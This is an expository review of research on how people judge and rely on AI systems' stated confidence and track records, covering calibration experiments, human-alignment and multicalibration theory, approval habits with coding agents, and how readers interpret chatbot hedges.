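Rechkemmer and Yin call the heavy reliance on observed accuracy potentially irrational because it rests on so few cases. A 95% confidence interval shows how few. Its lower end is the true success rate $p$ at which a record this good or better would turn up only 2.5% of the time. For 19 right out of 20, that is

$$20\,p^{19}(1-p)+p^{20}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.75$$

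The upper end, found the same way, is 99.9%. For 11 right out of 20, the interval runs from 32% to 77%. The two intervals overlap slightly, so a model that is right 76% of the time could have produced either record.

A rough estimate was still good enough for the choice these people faced. Working alone in Phase 1, they were right 53.6% of the time, and they had just seen their own scores. A model with 19 right out of 20 is almost certainly better than that, while a model with 11 right may be no better, so it is sensible to follow the first and hesitate over the second. It is also sensible to discount a stated accuracy of 90% after seeing 11 right out of 20, because a model with that accuracy would produce that result less than once in 10,000 tries. But it would be a mistake to treat every case the same because of the record when the model's confidence can help distinguish between them. Rechkemmer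 and Yin make this point too, and add that 20 predictions are too few to show whether the confidence numbers are calibrated.

People also favoured observed accuracy in an earlier study that used the same task without confidence numbers. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, told 1,994 people that a model's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or told them nothing, and halfway through revealed that it had got 80% right so far. The stated figure affected how often people followed the model, but less so after they had seen the record. In a follow-up where the observed accuracy was 55%, the stated figure had almost no effect. People seemed to compare the model's score with their own and to trust the model more if it had done better than they had.

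Even so, people adjusted their reliance less than the stated accuracy warranted. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, point out that people in that study agreed with the model on about 75% of final answers when told no accuracy, and on only about 80% when told it was 90% or 95%. He and colleagues wondered whether people don't understand such percentages, so they used familiar analogies to explain an accuracy of 75% to people judging loan applications, but reliance did not improve. They suspect that people overrate their own skill at the task, an effect Agarwal and colleagues later measured.

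### Judging an AI without any feedback

Overseers often can't find out how many of an AI's answers were right, or they find out too late for it to help. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied what people use instead. They kept the speed-dating task but left out the confidence numbers. A pilot study had identified profiles on which most people confidently gave the same answer. In the main experiment, 301 people worked through 20 of these profiles and then 10 on which people tend to be unsure. The model was right on 14 of the first 20 in every group, but it agreed with the majority's confident answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group.

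All groups saw the same predictions on the last ten profiles. People whose model had agreed with them most switched to its answer most often (*d* = 0.49 between the highest and lowest groups). They also thought their model was more accurate, although the three models had identical scores. They relied on it more even when its predictions were wrong.

On 6 of the first 20 profiles, the majority was confidently wrong. The model that always agreed with the majority made the same six errors. The model that agreed least got those six right but got six others wrong that people could handle themselves. People relied on this model least, even though it had the most to add to their judgment.

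Judging by agreement is not foolish in itself. Suppose a person is right on a share $a$ of the yes-or-no questions they feel sure about, the model is right on a share $m$ of them, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement}=am+(1-a)(1-m)=(1-a)+(2a-1)\,m$$

If $a$ is 95%, each extra point of model accuracy raises agreement by 0.9 points, so agreement is a good guide to the model's accuracy. If $a$ is 70%, as it was for the majority on Lu and Yin's 20 profiles, each extra point raises agreement by only 0.4 points. If the person and the model share misconceptions, they can agree on every case without that agreement being evidence that the model is accurate.

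In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 profiles that the model had got either 50% or 80% right. People then relied more on the model with the better score, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a clear effect.

A third experiment, with 402 people and again no feedback, varied how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. When the model contradicted answers people were sure of, they relied on it less only if they had also felt sure of the answers on which they agreed. Those who had mostly agreed with it while unsure of themselves relied on it just as much. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel unsure of their own ability may fail to take such a contradiction as a warning. The evidence from this experiment is weaker, because Lu and Yin had to drop about a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable.

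### What a few confident errors do

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured how much a few failures reduce people's trust in an AI. Across several versions of a betting game, 297 people saw an AI's answers to 60 questions, with its confidence in each. For each answer, they judged whether it was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and immediately learned the outcome. The questions concerned invented facts, so nobody could look up the answers.

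In ordinary rounds, the simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. One group saw only ordinary rounds. Another saw ten ordinary rounds, then five wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary rounds. The first group bet about 7 cents on average, and the second about 5 cents.

The five errors still lowered people's bets after round 40, when the AI had been behaving normally for at least 25 rounds. People who had seen the errors judged its answers correctly almost as often as the control group did (90% of the time against 92%), but they bet 5.3 cents against the control group's 6.8. Errors on mathematics questions also lowered bets on trivia questions, and errors on trivia lowered bets on mathematics, though bets fell more on the kind of question the AI had got wrong.

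A single confident error had no clear effect. Three confident errors reduced bets by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, but seven or nine reduced them no further. Each group had 27 to 39 people, so the differences between these groups may be due to chance. Right answers given with low confidence reduced trust less than confident errors did, but reduced earnings nearly as much. Participants earned 5.2 cents a round in the control group, 4.2 after five right answers given with low confidence and 4.0 after five confident errors.

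These bets measure caution more than judgment. Wins and losses were equal, so somebody who is right 90% of the time should always bet the full 10 cents, earning about 8 cents a round on average. By that standard, even the control group bet far too little. But where an error does much more harm than a right answer does good, the same reluctance after five confident errors could be wise. By the last round, a participant would have seen only about 24 answers above 55% confidence since those errors, all of them right. By the rule of three, that record is still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 12%.

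The ordinary rounds in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment, which they call calibrated, are better described as discriminating, like Fregosi and colleagues' labels. Every answer above 55% confidence was right and every answer below 45% was wrong, which gives an AUROC of about 0.96 and an ECE of about 27 percentage points. Participants could have learned from the first ten rounds that an answer with 70% confidence was always right, and the confident errors broke that rule.

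### Learning what a confidence number means

The AI in the betting game changed its behaviour partway through, whereas in *Learning to Trust*, ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers kept the relation between confidence and accuracy fixed and measured how well 200 people learned it over 50 trials. Participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw the AI's answer to which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do better than chance only by learning from the feedback after each trial how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

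The AI was right half the time in every group. What differed was the mapping from accuracy to confidence:

| Mapping | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
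| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to read the overconfident and underconfident AIs just as well as the standard one, but found the reversed mapping much harder. Li and Steyvers counted anyone with 60% accuracy or lower over the last 20 trials as a non-learner. Non-learners made up 44% of the group with the reversed AI and less than 15% of each of the other groups.

Their model of the learning process assumes that a person converts the AI's confidence $c$ into a private estimate $v$ of the chance that it is right:

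$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is baseline trust, which sets what the person makes of a confidence of 50%, and $w$ is how strongly they respond to changes in confidence. With $b=0$ and $w=1$, the person takes the number at face value. It is the same family of curves that Vodrahalli and colleagues used to inflate the numbers on the screen, except that here the adjustment happens in the reader's head. After each trial the person compares $v$ with the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and shifts both quantities in proportion to the error:

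$$b\leftarrow b+\alpha_b\,(g-v),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ can differ from person to person, and depending on whether the AI was right or wrong. On average, people started with $b$ at about 0.60 and $w$ at about 0.69, so they read 90% confidence as an 89% chance of being right and 50% confidence as a 65% chance. Suppose the overconfident AI then gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence. Using Li and Steyvers's average fitted rates for that group (0.46 for $b$ and 0.05 for $w$), $b$ drops to 0.19 and $w$ to 0.59, so the person now reads 90% as 82% and 50% as 55%. One confident mistake mostly lowers trust at every level of confidence, much as it did in the betting game. Right answers from the same AI mainly raised $w$.

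By the last trial, people with the overconfident AI had a $b$ of about −1.9 and a $w$ of nearly 3, so they read a stated 60% as roughly a one-in-three chance and a stated 80% as nearly 90%. With the reversed AI, learners ended with an average $w$ of −2.15, meaning that they trusted the AI more when its stated confidence was lower. Non-learners ended with a $w$ of almost exactly zero, because they had stopped believing the confidence numbers but hadn't worked out that they could reverse them.

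In this experiment, stated confidence and track record were more useful together than either was alone. The track record alone was useless, because a 50% success rate gives no reason to accept or reject an answer. Taking the overconfident AI at face value by accepting every answer above 50% confidence would have given about 75% accuracy. An ideal learner who combined the confidence numbers with the outcomes could have reached 97%, and real people reached 87%. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants could not have combined them this way, because they received one total for 20 predictions and never learned which ones were right.

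The conditions made learning unusually easy. The three ordinary mappings had nearly perfect discrimination, so people only needed to learn a cutoff. With a weaker signal, they would learn less in 50 trials. Li and Steyvers also expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing. In their equations, without the outcome $g$ there is no error to learn from, so $b$ and $w$ stay at their starting values.

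Partial feedback is a further problem. Lu and Yin mention a college that never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. Similarly, an overseer who reviews only the low-confidence answers may never learn whether the accepted ones were right. The track record then comes from answers the AI was unsure about and leaves out the ones the overseer relies on. Overseers therefore also need to check some of the confident answers, even though each check will usually seem a waste of time.

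### Approval habits with coding agents

Field data from AI coding agents cover much longer periods than these experiments, but with less control and no confidence numbers. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has by default asked users to approve each action before taking it. New users turned off these requests entirely in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article about a study Anthropic published in February 2026. Among people with 750 or more sessions, the share was above 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same study. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in.

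In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may just be changing a default they never liked. There is also a selection effect, since people who had bad experiences with the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

Users' knowledge of the subject matters, as does their experience with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, compares users by how well they appeared to understand the task. The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. Experts may give the agent more room because they can judge the result, or they may write instructions that take more steps to carry out.

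Longer experience can also make review worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. In a test it describes, 1,053 paid testers did coding work and were asked partway through to approve a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

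Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had little of their own to lose. But the decline within sessions is what one would expect if people generalise from a run of harmless requests. Like Lonkar's thousand invoices from one template, such a track record of routine commands provides little evidence about an unusual one. The test can't separate trust from fatigue, since a tester who approves the sixtieth request unread may have decided the agent is safe or may just be tired of reading.

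## A card game testing whether AI confidence fits the player's own judgment

Li and Steyvers's participants had no useful opinion about the coloured dots, so they only had to learn how reliable the AI's confidence was. A doctor reading a scan has both the AI's stated confidence and their own opinion, which often draws on information the AI didn't have. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that calibrated confidence can be inadequate for someone in that position, even if they reason sensibly.

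### A calibrated AI that a sensible person can't fully use

Suppose a doctor has to predict whether a treatment will work. The AI's number is the chance that it will, and it is always either 40% or 60%. Before seeing the number, the doctor leans for or against. The four combinations are equally common, and the treatment works this often in each:

| | Doctor leans against | Doctor leans for | Average |
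|---|---|---|---|
| AI's number is 40% | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| AI's number is 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 45% | 55% | |

The AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated, since the treatment works for 40% of the patients the AI gives a 40% chance and 60% of those it gives a 60% chance. The doctor's leaning is informative too, because the treatment works more often when the doctor leans toward it. Alone, the AI would be right 60% of the time and the doctor 55%.

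The best rule predicts success in the two cells where the chance of success is above 50% and failure in the other two. It is right 90%, 70%, 80% and 60% of the time in the four cells, or 75% overall. But, oddly, a doctor who leans toward the treatment has to predict success when the AI's number is 40% and failure when it is 60%.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a rule monotone if higher confidence, whether the AI's or the person's, never makes the person less inclined to predict the event. They argue that a rational person follows such a rule. The best monotone rule here predicts success unless the AI's number is low and the doctor also leans against success. It is right 90%, 70%, 80% and 40% of the time in the four cases, or 70% overall.

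They prove that there are infinitely many situations like this, in which the AI is perfectly calibrated, the person's confidence is informative and every monotone rule does worse than the best rule. A better model would not necessarily help, because the proof covers an AI whose number is exactly the true chance given everything the AI can see. The problem comes from information only the person has. The AI is calibrated on average over the doctor's leanings, even though a higher number goes with a higher true chance at one leaning and a lower true chance at the other.

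A doctor who had this table could follow the best rule, but the rule is hard to discover. Many of Li and Steyvers's participants never learned to read the reversed AI, even though they only had to reverse every number. This doctor would have to take the numbers as given when leaning against and reverse them when leaning for.

The theorem shows that such situations exist, but not that they are common or make decisions much worse. In the example, the best rule is 15 points more accurate than the AI alone, and the sensible doctor is still 10 points more accurate than the AI.

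### Human-alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human-alignment. Let $b$ be the AI's number and $h$ the person's own confidence that the event will happen, formed before seeing $b$. The two are perfectly aligned if

$$P(\text{event}\mid b,h)\;\le\;P(\text{event}\mid b',h')\qquad\text{whenever } b\le b' \text{ and } h\le h'$$

If both the AI and the person are at least as confident about one case as about another, the event must be at least as likely in the first case. The doctor's table breaks this rule twice, because the probability drops from 80% to 40% along the second row and from 70% to 40% down the second column. The larger drop, 40 points, is the maximum alignment error.

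With perfect alignment, some monotone rule is optimal. With imperfect alignment, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that if a right decision is worth one point and a wrong one nothing, the best monotone rule falls short of the best possible rule by at most 2.5 times the alignment error. This limit is informative only when the error is small. In the doctor example, the error is 0.4, so the limit is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, or 100 percentage points, while the actual loss is 5 points.

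One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, a method from algorithmic fairness research that calibrates a system separately within each group. Here the groups are the levels of the person's own confidence. The system first asks which way the doctor leans. If the doctor leans against, it replaces 40% with 10% and 60% with 80%. If the doctor leans for, it replaces 40% with 70% and 60% with 40%. A displayed 70% now means a 70% chance whatever the doctor thought beforehand, so a higher number always means success is more likely. A doctor who predicts success whenever the displayed number is above 50% will be right 75% of the time.

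This is ordinary recalibration, done once for each level of the person's confidence, so the displayed number already includes the doctor's opinion. A doctor who sees 40% and nudges it up because of an earlier leaning in favour is counting that leaning twice. This mistake seems likely, because the people in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave their own evidence too much weight. If nobody made it, software could make the final decision, and the doctor's contribution would be the first judgment.

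Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of misalignment in 15,063 judgments that Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected about paintings, sarcasm, cities and incomes. The AI's confidence was nearly aligned with people's own confidence on the cities task and least aligned on the incomes task. The cities task was also the only one where people with the AI's advice did better than the AI alone. But the four tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urged caution about the conclusion until someone varied alignment within a single task.

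### The game

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a card game played by 703 people recruited online. In each of 24 rounds, the game drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card and gave a confidence that it was red. The player then saw the AI's confidence and could change both answers. A correct final guess won a point, a wrong one lost a point, and each point was worth £0.12.

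The AI was calibrated by design. For each percentage it could show, the game had two piles, one with more red cards than the percentage implied and one with fewer by the same amount. For example, 69% corresponds to 45 red cards, so when the AI showed 69%, one pile had more than 45 and the other had fewer.

The experimenters varied alignment by choosing which 21 cards the player saw. One group saw a random sample. A second saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's number, so a pile redder than the number looked even redder. A third saw a sample biased toward the AI's number. If the pile was redder than that number, each black card had four times a red card's odds of appearing. At any given AI number, these players therefore tended to see fewer red cards when the pile had more of them, much as the doctor's leaning pointed the wrong way when the AI's number was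 60%.

A fourth group saw the same cards as the third, but the experimenters had multicalibrated the AI's confidence using the games of 302 other players. Each group had about 100 people.

| Cards the player saw | Maximum alignment error (points) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 6 | 5.5 |
| Biased away from the AI's number | 10 | 9.0 |
| Biased toward the AI's number | 20 | 3.6 |
| Biased toward the AI's number, with corrected confidence | 12 | 3.3 |

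Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez note that the least aligned of the three uncorrected groups also had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). Anyone choosing among those three by ECE would therefore have picked the AI whose confidence least fitted the players' own judgment.

The study compared the groups mainly by how often players ended on the better colour, meaning the one that made up most of the pile, not by points won. When a player's first guess was the worse colour, the two better-aligned groups ended on the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often than the least aligned group. When the first guess was already the better colour, they switched away from it 1 or 2 percentage points more often. Most first guesses were the better colour, so the overall benefit was much smaller than 15 percentage points. Less aligned groups also made less accurate final guesses on average,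 which means lower expected winnings.

### What produced the gain

The design makes much of the 15-point difference almost inevitable. In the least aligned group, the cards were biased toward the AI's number, so when they misled a player, the AI usually favoured the same wrong colour and could hardly correct the mistake. In the group with the opposite bias, when the cards misled a player, the AI tended to favour the right colour. The same overlap of errors limited people in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, and it would matter even to someone who read the AI's confidence perfectly.

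The theorem, however, is about the accuracy lost by following a monotone rule. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated the best result any monotone rule could have achieved in each group, and found that it barely differed between them. The players' behaviour was monotone on average, as the theory assumes, but that can't have reduced their accuracy much. The game shows that people did better with a better-aligned AI, but it doesn't show that the theorem's mechanism was the reason.

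The fourth group is a cleaner test because its players saw the same cards as the third group and only the AI's numbers differed. Multicalibration cut the maximum alignment error from 20 points to 12. Players then chose the better colour in the end about 2 percentage points more often, whether their first guess had been good or bad, though the evidence was strong for good first guesses and weak for bad ones. On typical piles, this gain would add about half a point over 24 rounds, worth 5p or 6p. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect from a finer correction or more data.

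The correction also relied on information that few overseers would have, the exact share of red cards in each pile. The software sorted past rounds by four levels of player confidence and five bands of AI confidence, leaving about 300 rounds in each of the 20 groups. It then set the AI's confidence for each group to the average share of red cards in that group's piles. An overseer sees only whether each case turned out right or wrong. With 300 such outcomes, a success rate near 50% is still uncertain by 5 or 6 points either way.

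### Learning the best rule from experience

Alignment might also help people learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how quickly someone can find the best rule by making decisions and seeing the outcomes. It measures regret, the total amount by which a learner's decisions fall short of the best rule's over $T$ cases.

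Without alignment, each combination of the AI's confidence and the person's own may need a separate answer. If there are $|\mathcal{B}|$ levels of AI confidence and $|\mathcal{H}|$ levels of human confidence, then for any method of learning there are situations where regret grows at least in proportion to

$$\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\cdot|\mathcal{B}|\cdot T}$$

With perfect alignment, the best rule is a cutoff. At each level of their own confidence, the person should predict the event whenever the AI's number is above a certain value. With four levels of human confidence and ten of AI confidence, the learner needs four cutoffs in place of 40 separate answers. Each outcome also shows how every possible cutoff at that level would have done. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give a method whose regret grows no faster than in proportion to

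$$\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\cdot T\log T}$$

These formulas no longer include the number of AI confidence levels, so an AI that reports its confidence in finer steps does not make learning harder. They also leave out constant factors, so they show how the difficulty grows but can't predict how many cases a particular reviewer needs.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the idea by running learning algorithms on the recorded card games and on the four older tasks. Algorithms that looked for cutoffs had lower regret than one that treated every combination of human and AI confidence separately, in all four card-game groups and in three of the four tasks. The cutoff algorithms needed the event to become more likely as the AI's confidence rose at most levels of human confidence, which is a weaker condition than perfect alignment. The exception was the income task, which didn't meet this condition. Only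 algorithms did the learning in these tests, though most of Li and Steyvers's participants learned a cutoff.

### Where alignment can and can't help an overseer

The theorems and the game cover decisions with two options and events with two outcomes. An overseer's choice fits this form if the event is whether the AI's answer is right and the decision is whether to accept it. This works better for a diagnosis or an invoice total than for a long report that is right in some places and wrong in others.

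A more serious restriction is that multicalibration requires the person to judge each case before seeing the AI's confidence. When an overseer accepts answers unchecked, nobody has judged them, so they all share one level of human confidence. Alignment then requires only that answers with higher AI confidence are right at least as often as those with lower confidence. Human-alignment matters for the cases a person does examine, while for unchecked answers the overseer still has to rely on discrimination and ordinary recalibration.

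For those cases, a record of the AI's confidence is not enough, even with a separate record of the person's. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning two or more calibrated predictions into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. The doctor's rule is an example. If the four cells in the table change to 70% and 10% in the first row and 20% and 100% in the second, all the averages stay the same. The AI alone is still right 60% of the time and the doctor alone 55%, but the doctor's rule drops from 70% to 40%. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to record both judgments and the outcome for each case.

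The record also has to include how sure the person was. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that combining the AI's confidence with only a person's verdict generally loses some of what the person knew, because a verdict alone doesn't convey how unsure they were. They add that people are typically poor at stating calibrated confidence. Multicalibration can tolerate that because it only needs a given level of confidence to mean the same thing in every case.

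That meaning can change as people use an AI. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. One group practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time but expressed its confidence cautiously. When they later worked without the AI, they gave fewer extreme answers and were better calibrated, though there was little sign that they had become better than the other groups at telling the cells apart. Two other groups saw the same AI's predictions, one with well-calibrated confidence and the other with no stated confidence, and neither group's calibration improved. The first group's improvement would make a correction fitted to their earlier judgments out of date.

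Reviewers also differ in how they use a confidence scale. Some of the novices spread their answers almost evenly across it, while others used only a few values near certainty, so 90% from one person might mean much the same as 70% from another. The card game's correction pooled 302 players and applied their average to everyone else. A hospital that did the same with its radiologists might adjust the AI's confidence to fit an average that matches none of them. Fitting the correction to one reviewer in the same detail would take about 6,000 of that reviewer's own cases with known outcomes.

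## How people read a chatbot's confidence from its words

Unlike the players in the card game, who saw a percentage, someone who asks a chatbot a question usually sees only prose and has to judge from the wording how likely the answer is to be right. Yet the model internally assigns probabilities to the answer it picks and to the alternatives, and these can serve as a confidence score. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information reaches the reader.

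### Two gaps between models and readers

The study's two main experiments had 301 participants. In the first, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. On the multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter it chose. On the trivia questions, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. Participants never saw these probabilities.

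Steyvers and colleagues compare people's estimates with the model's internal confidence on calibration and discrimination. The calibration gap is the expected calibration error (ECE) of people's estimates minus that of the model's confidence. The discrimination gap is the model's AUROC minus people's AUROC. The table also includes results from the second experiment for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

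| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's internal confidence (points) | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| ECE, people reading ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| ECE, people reading matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| AUROC, model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC, people reading matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

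With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy by a wide margin. GPT-4o mini had a calibration gap of only 2 points, but its discrimination gap of 0.19 was the largest of the three models. Anyone who looked only at calibration would have concluded that people's confidence in this model's answers was about as reliable as the model's own.

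The choice of questions affects the ECE figures. The researchers picked questions that spread the model's confidence fairly evenly, which made the trivia much harder than usual for GPT-4o mini. It got 63% right, compared with 85% on a broader sample, so people who expected its ordinary performance would have looked overconfident for that reason alone. The same explanation doesn't work for PaLM 2, which got 50% right on the selected questions and 51% on the full set.

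People's self-rated expertise in a topic made little difference. Among people judging GPT-3.5, those who rated their expertise above 50% had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others.

All three models are now several generations old. Newer ones may phrase their answers differently, and the quality of their internal confidence may also differ, so these gaps aren't reliable estimates for current models. How people read explanations has probably changed less.

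### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the second experiment, 179 new participants saw explanations in nine versions. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer, in a long explanation, a short one or a bare sentence of about nine words. Each question appeared in every version about equally often, regardless of the model's internal confidence.

People gave their lowest estimates to "not sure" and their highest to "sure". They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the sentence alone. Both figures are low partly because the wording in this comparison was unrelated to the model's confidence.

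*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, similarly found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. An explanation can evidently help readers who find a flaw in it, but a fluent one without visible flaws mostly makes the answer more persuasive.

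To see what effect matched wording would have, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings from the second experiment where the wording happened to fit the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "not sure" up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, as the table shows. People reading GPT-4o mini's matched explanations had a lower ECE than the model itself, whose internal confidence was somewhat too low on the trivia.

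This was a simulation, and the researchers chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had an AUROC of 0.65 and an ECE of 20 points. That is still better than with ordinary explanations, but the improvement is little more than half as large as with the best cutoffs. In a further experiment, 81 people read explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less sure, and the improvement after matching was similar.

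Forcing a model to express doubt can also change what it argues. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to explain why it was not sure, it wrongly objected that the carts might be moving in different directions. A reader who understood the physics would have learned more from that mistake than from the expression of doubt.

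Matched wording helped participants see which of the model's answers were doubtful, but it did not improve their own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer and chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. An overseer who can spot doubtful answers but can't improve on them gains from the wording only if there is somebody more knowledgeable to escalate to.

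### What a hedge conveys

The experiment used three fixed phrases, while chatbots use hundreds. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". Phrases with similar meanings had quite different effects. People relied on answers beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's".

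Even a single reader takes a phrase to mean a range of confidence levels. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, showed native speakers of seven languages answers with various hedges, written by GPT-5 mini. Participants gave the lowest and highest confidence that the AI seemed to have in each answer. The average range was 23 points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. For some phrases, different people gave ranges that did not overlap.

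Readings also differed between languages. Italian and Hindi speakers tended to read weak phrases as more confident than speakers of other languages did, and Japanese speakers tended to read strong phrases as less confident. Each language had its own set of generated phrases and at most ten readers, so some of these differences may come from the phrases or from a few individual readers.

An overseer with a track record could recalibrate phrases as well as numbers, but would first have to group the phrases, because many would occur too rarely to have a reliable success rate. Terranova and colleagues built a tool that could help with the grouping. It estimates how people will interpret a new phrase from its similarity to phrases they have already rated, and its estimates differed from people's average rating by a mean of 7.5 points. The overseer would still need the track record to find out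 how often answers with a given phrase are right, because the tool only predicts how people will interpret it.

### Hedges that had nothing to do with accuracy

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether first-person hedging reduces over-reliance. In a preregistered experiment, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine and others did not. The answers actually came from Microsoft's Copilot and were chosen so that four were right and four wrong. For one group, some of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for another, with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

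People who saw no hedges agreed with the AI 81% of the time and got 64% of the questions right. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 75% and accuracy rose to 73%. An exploratory analysis attributed the gain to people following fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

This result is odd because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random. A hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one, and a reader who knew that would have ignored the hedges. People in the first-person group were about equally accurate on hedged answers (76%) and unhedged ones (74%). The hedges seem to have made them more careful in general without helping them tell which answers to doubt.

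General caution helped because the AI was right only half the time, while people without it, nearly all of whom searched the web, got 74% right. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same hedges would have pushed people away from it and toward a worse source. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, inflated confidence helped because the advice was much better than people's own judgment.

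First-person hedges also reduced people's stated willingness to use the system, from 3.3 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to leave them out, even when they would improve people's decisions.

### Confidence labels next to an answer

A chatbot could instead show its confidence in a label separate from the text. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied such labels through eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly, and an experiment with 5,151 more.

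The interviewees all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

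These readings have very different consequences. Suppose an answer with 20 statements is labeled 85%. On the first reading, there is a 15% chance that something in the answer is wrong. On the second, three of the statements are wrong. On the last, a person might accept all 20 without checking them. The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, were too few to show how common each reading is, but enough to show that a bare percentage is ambiguous.

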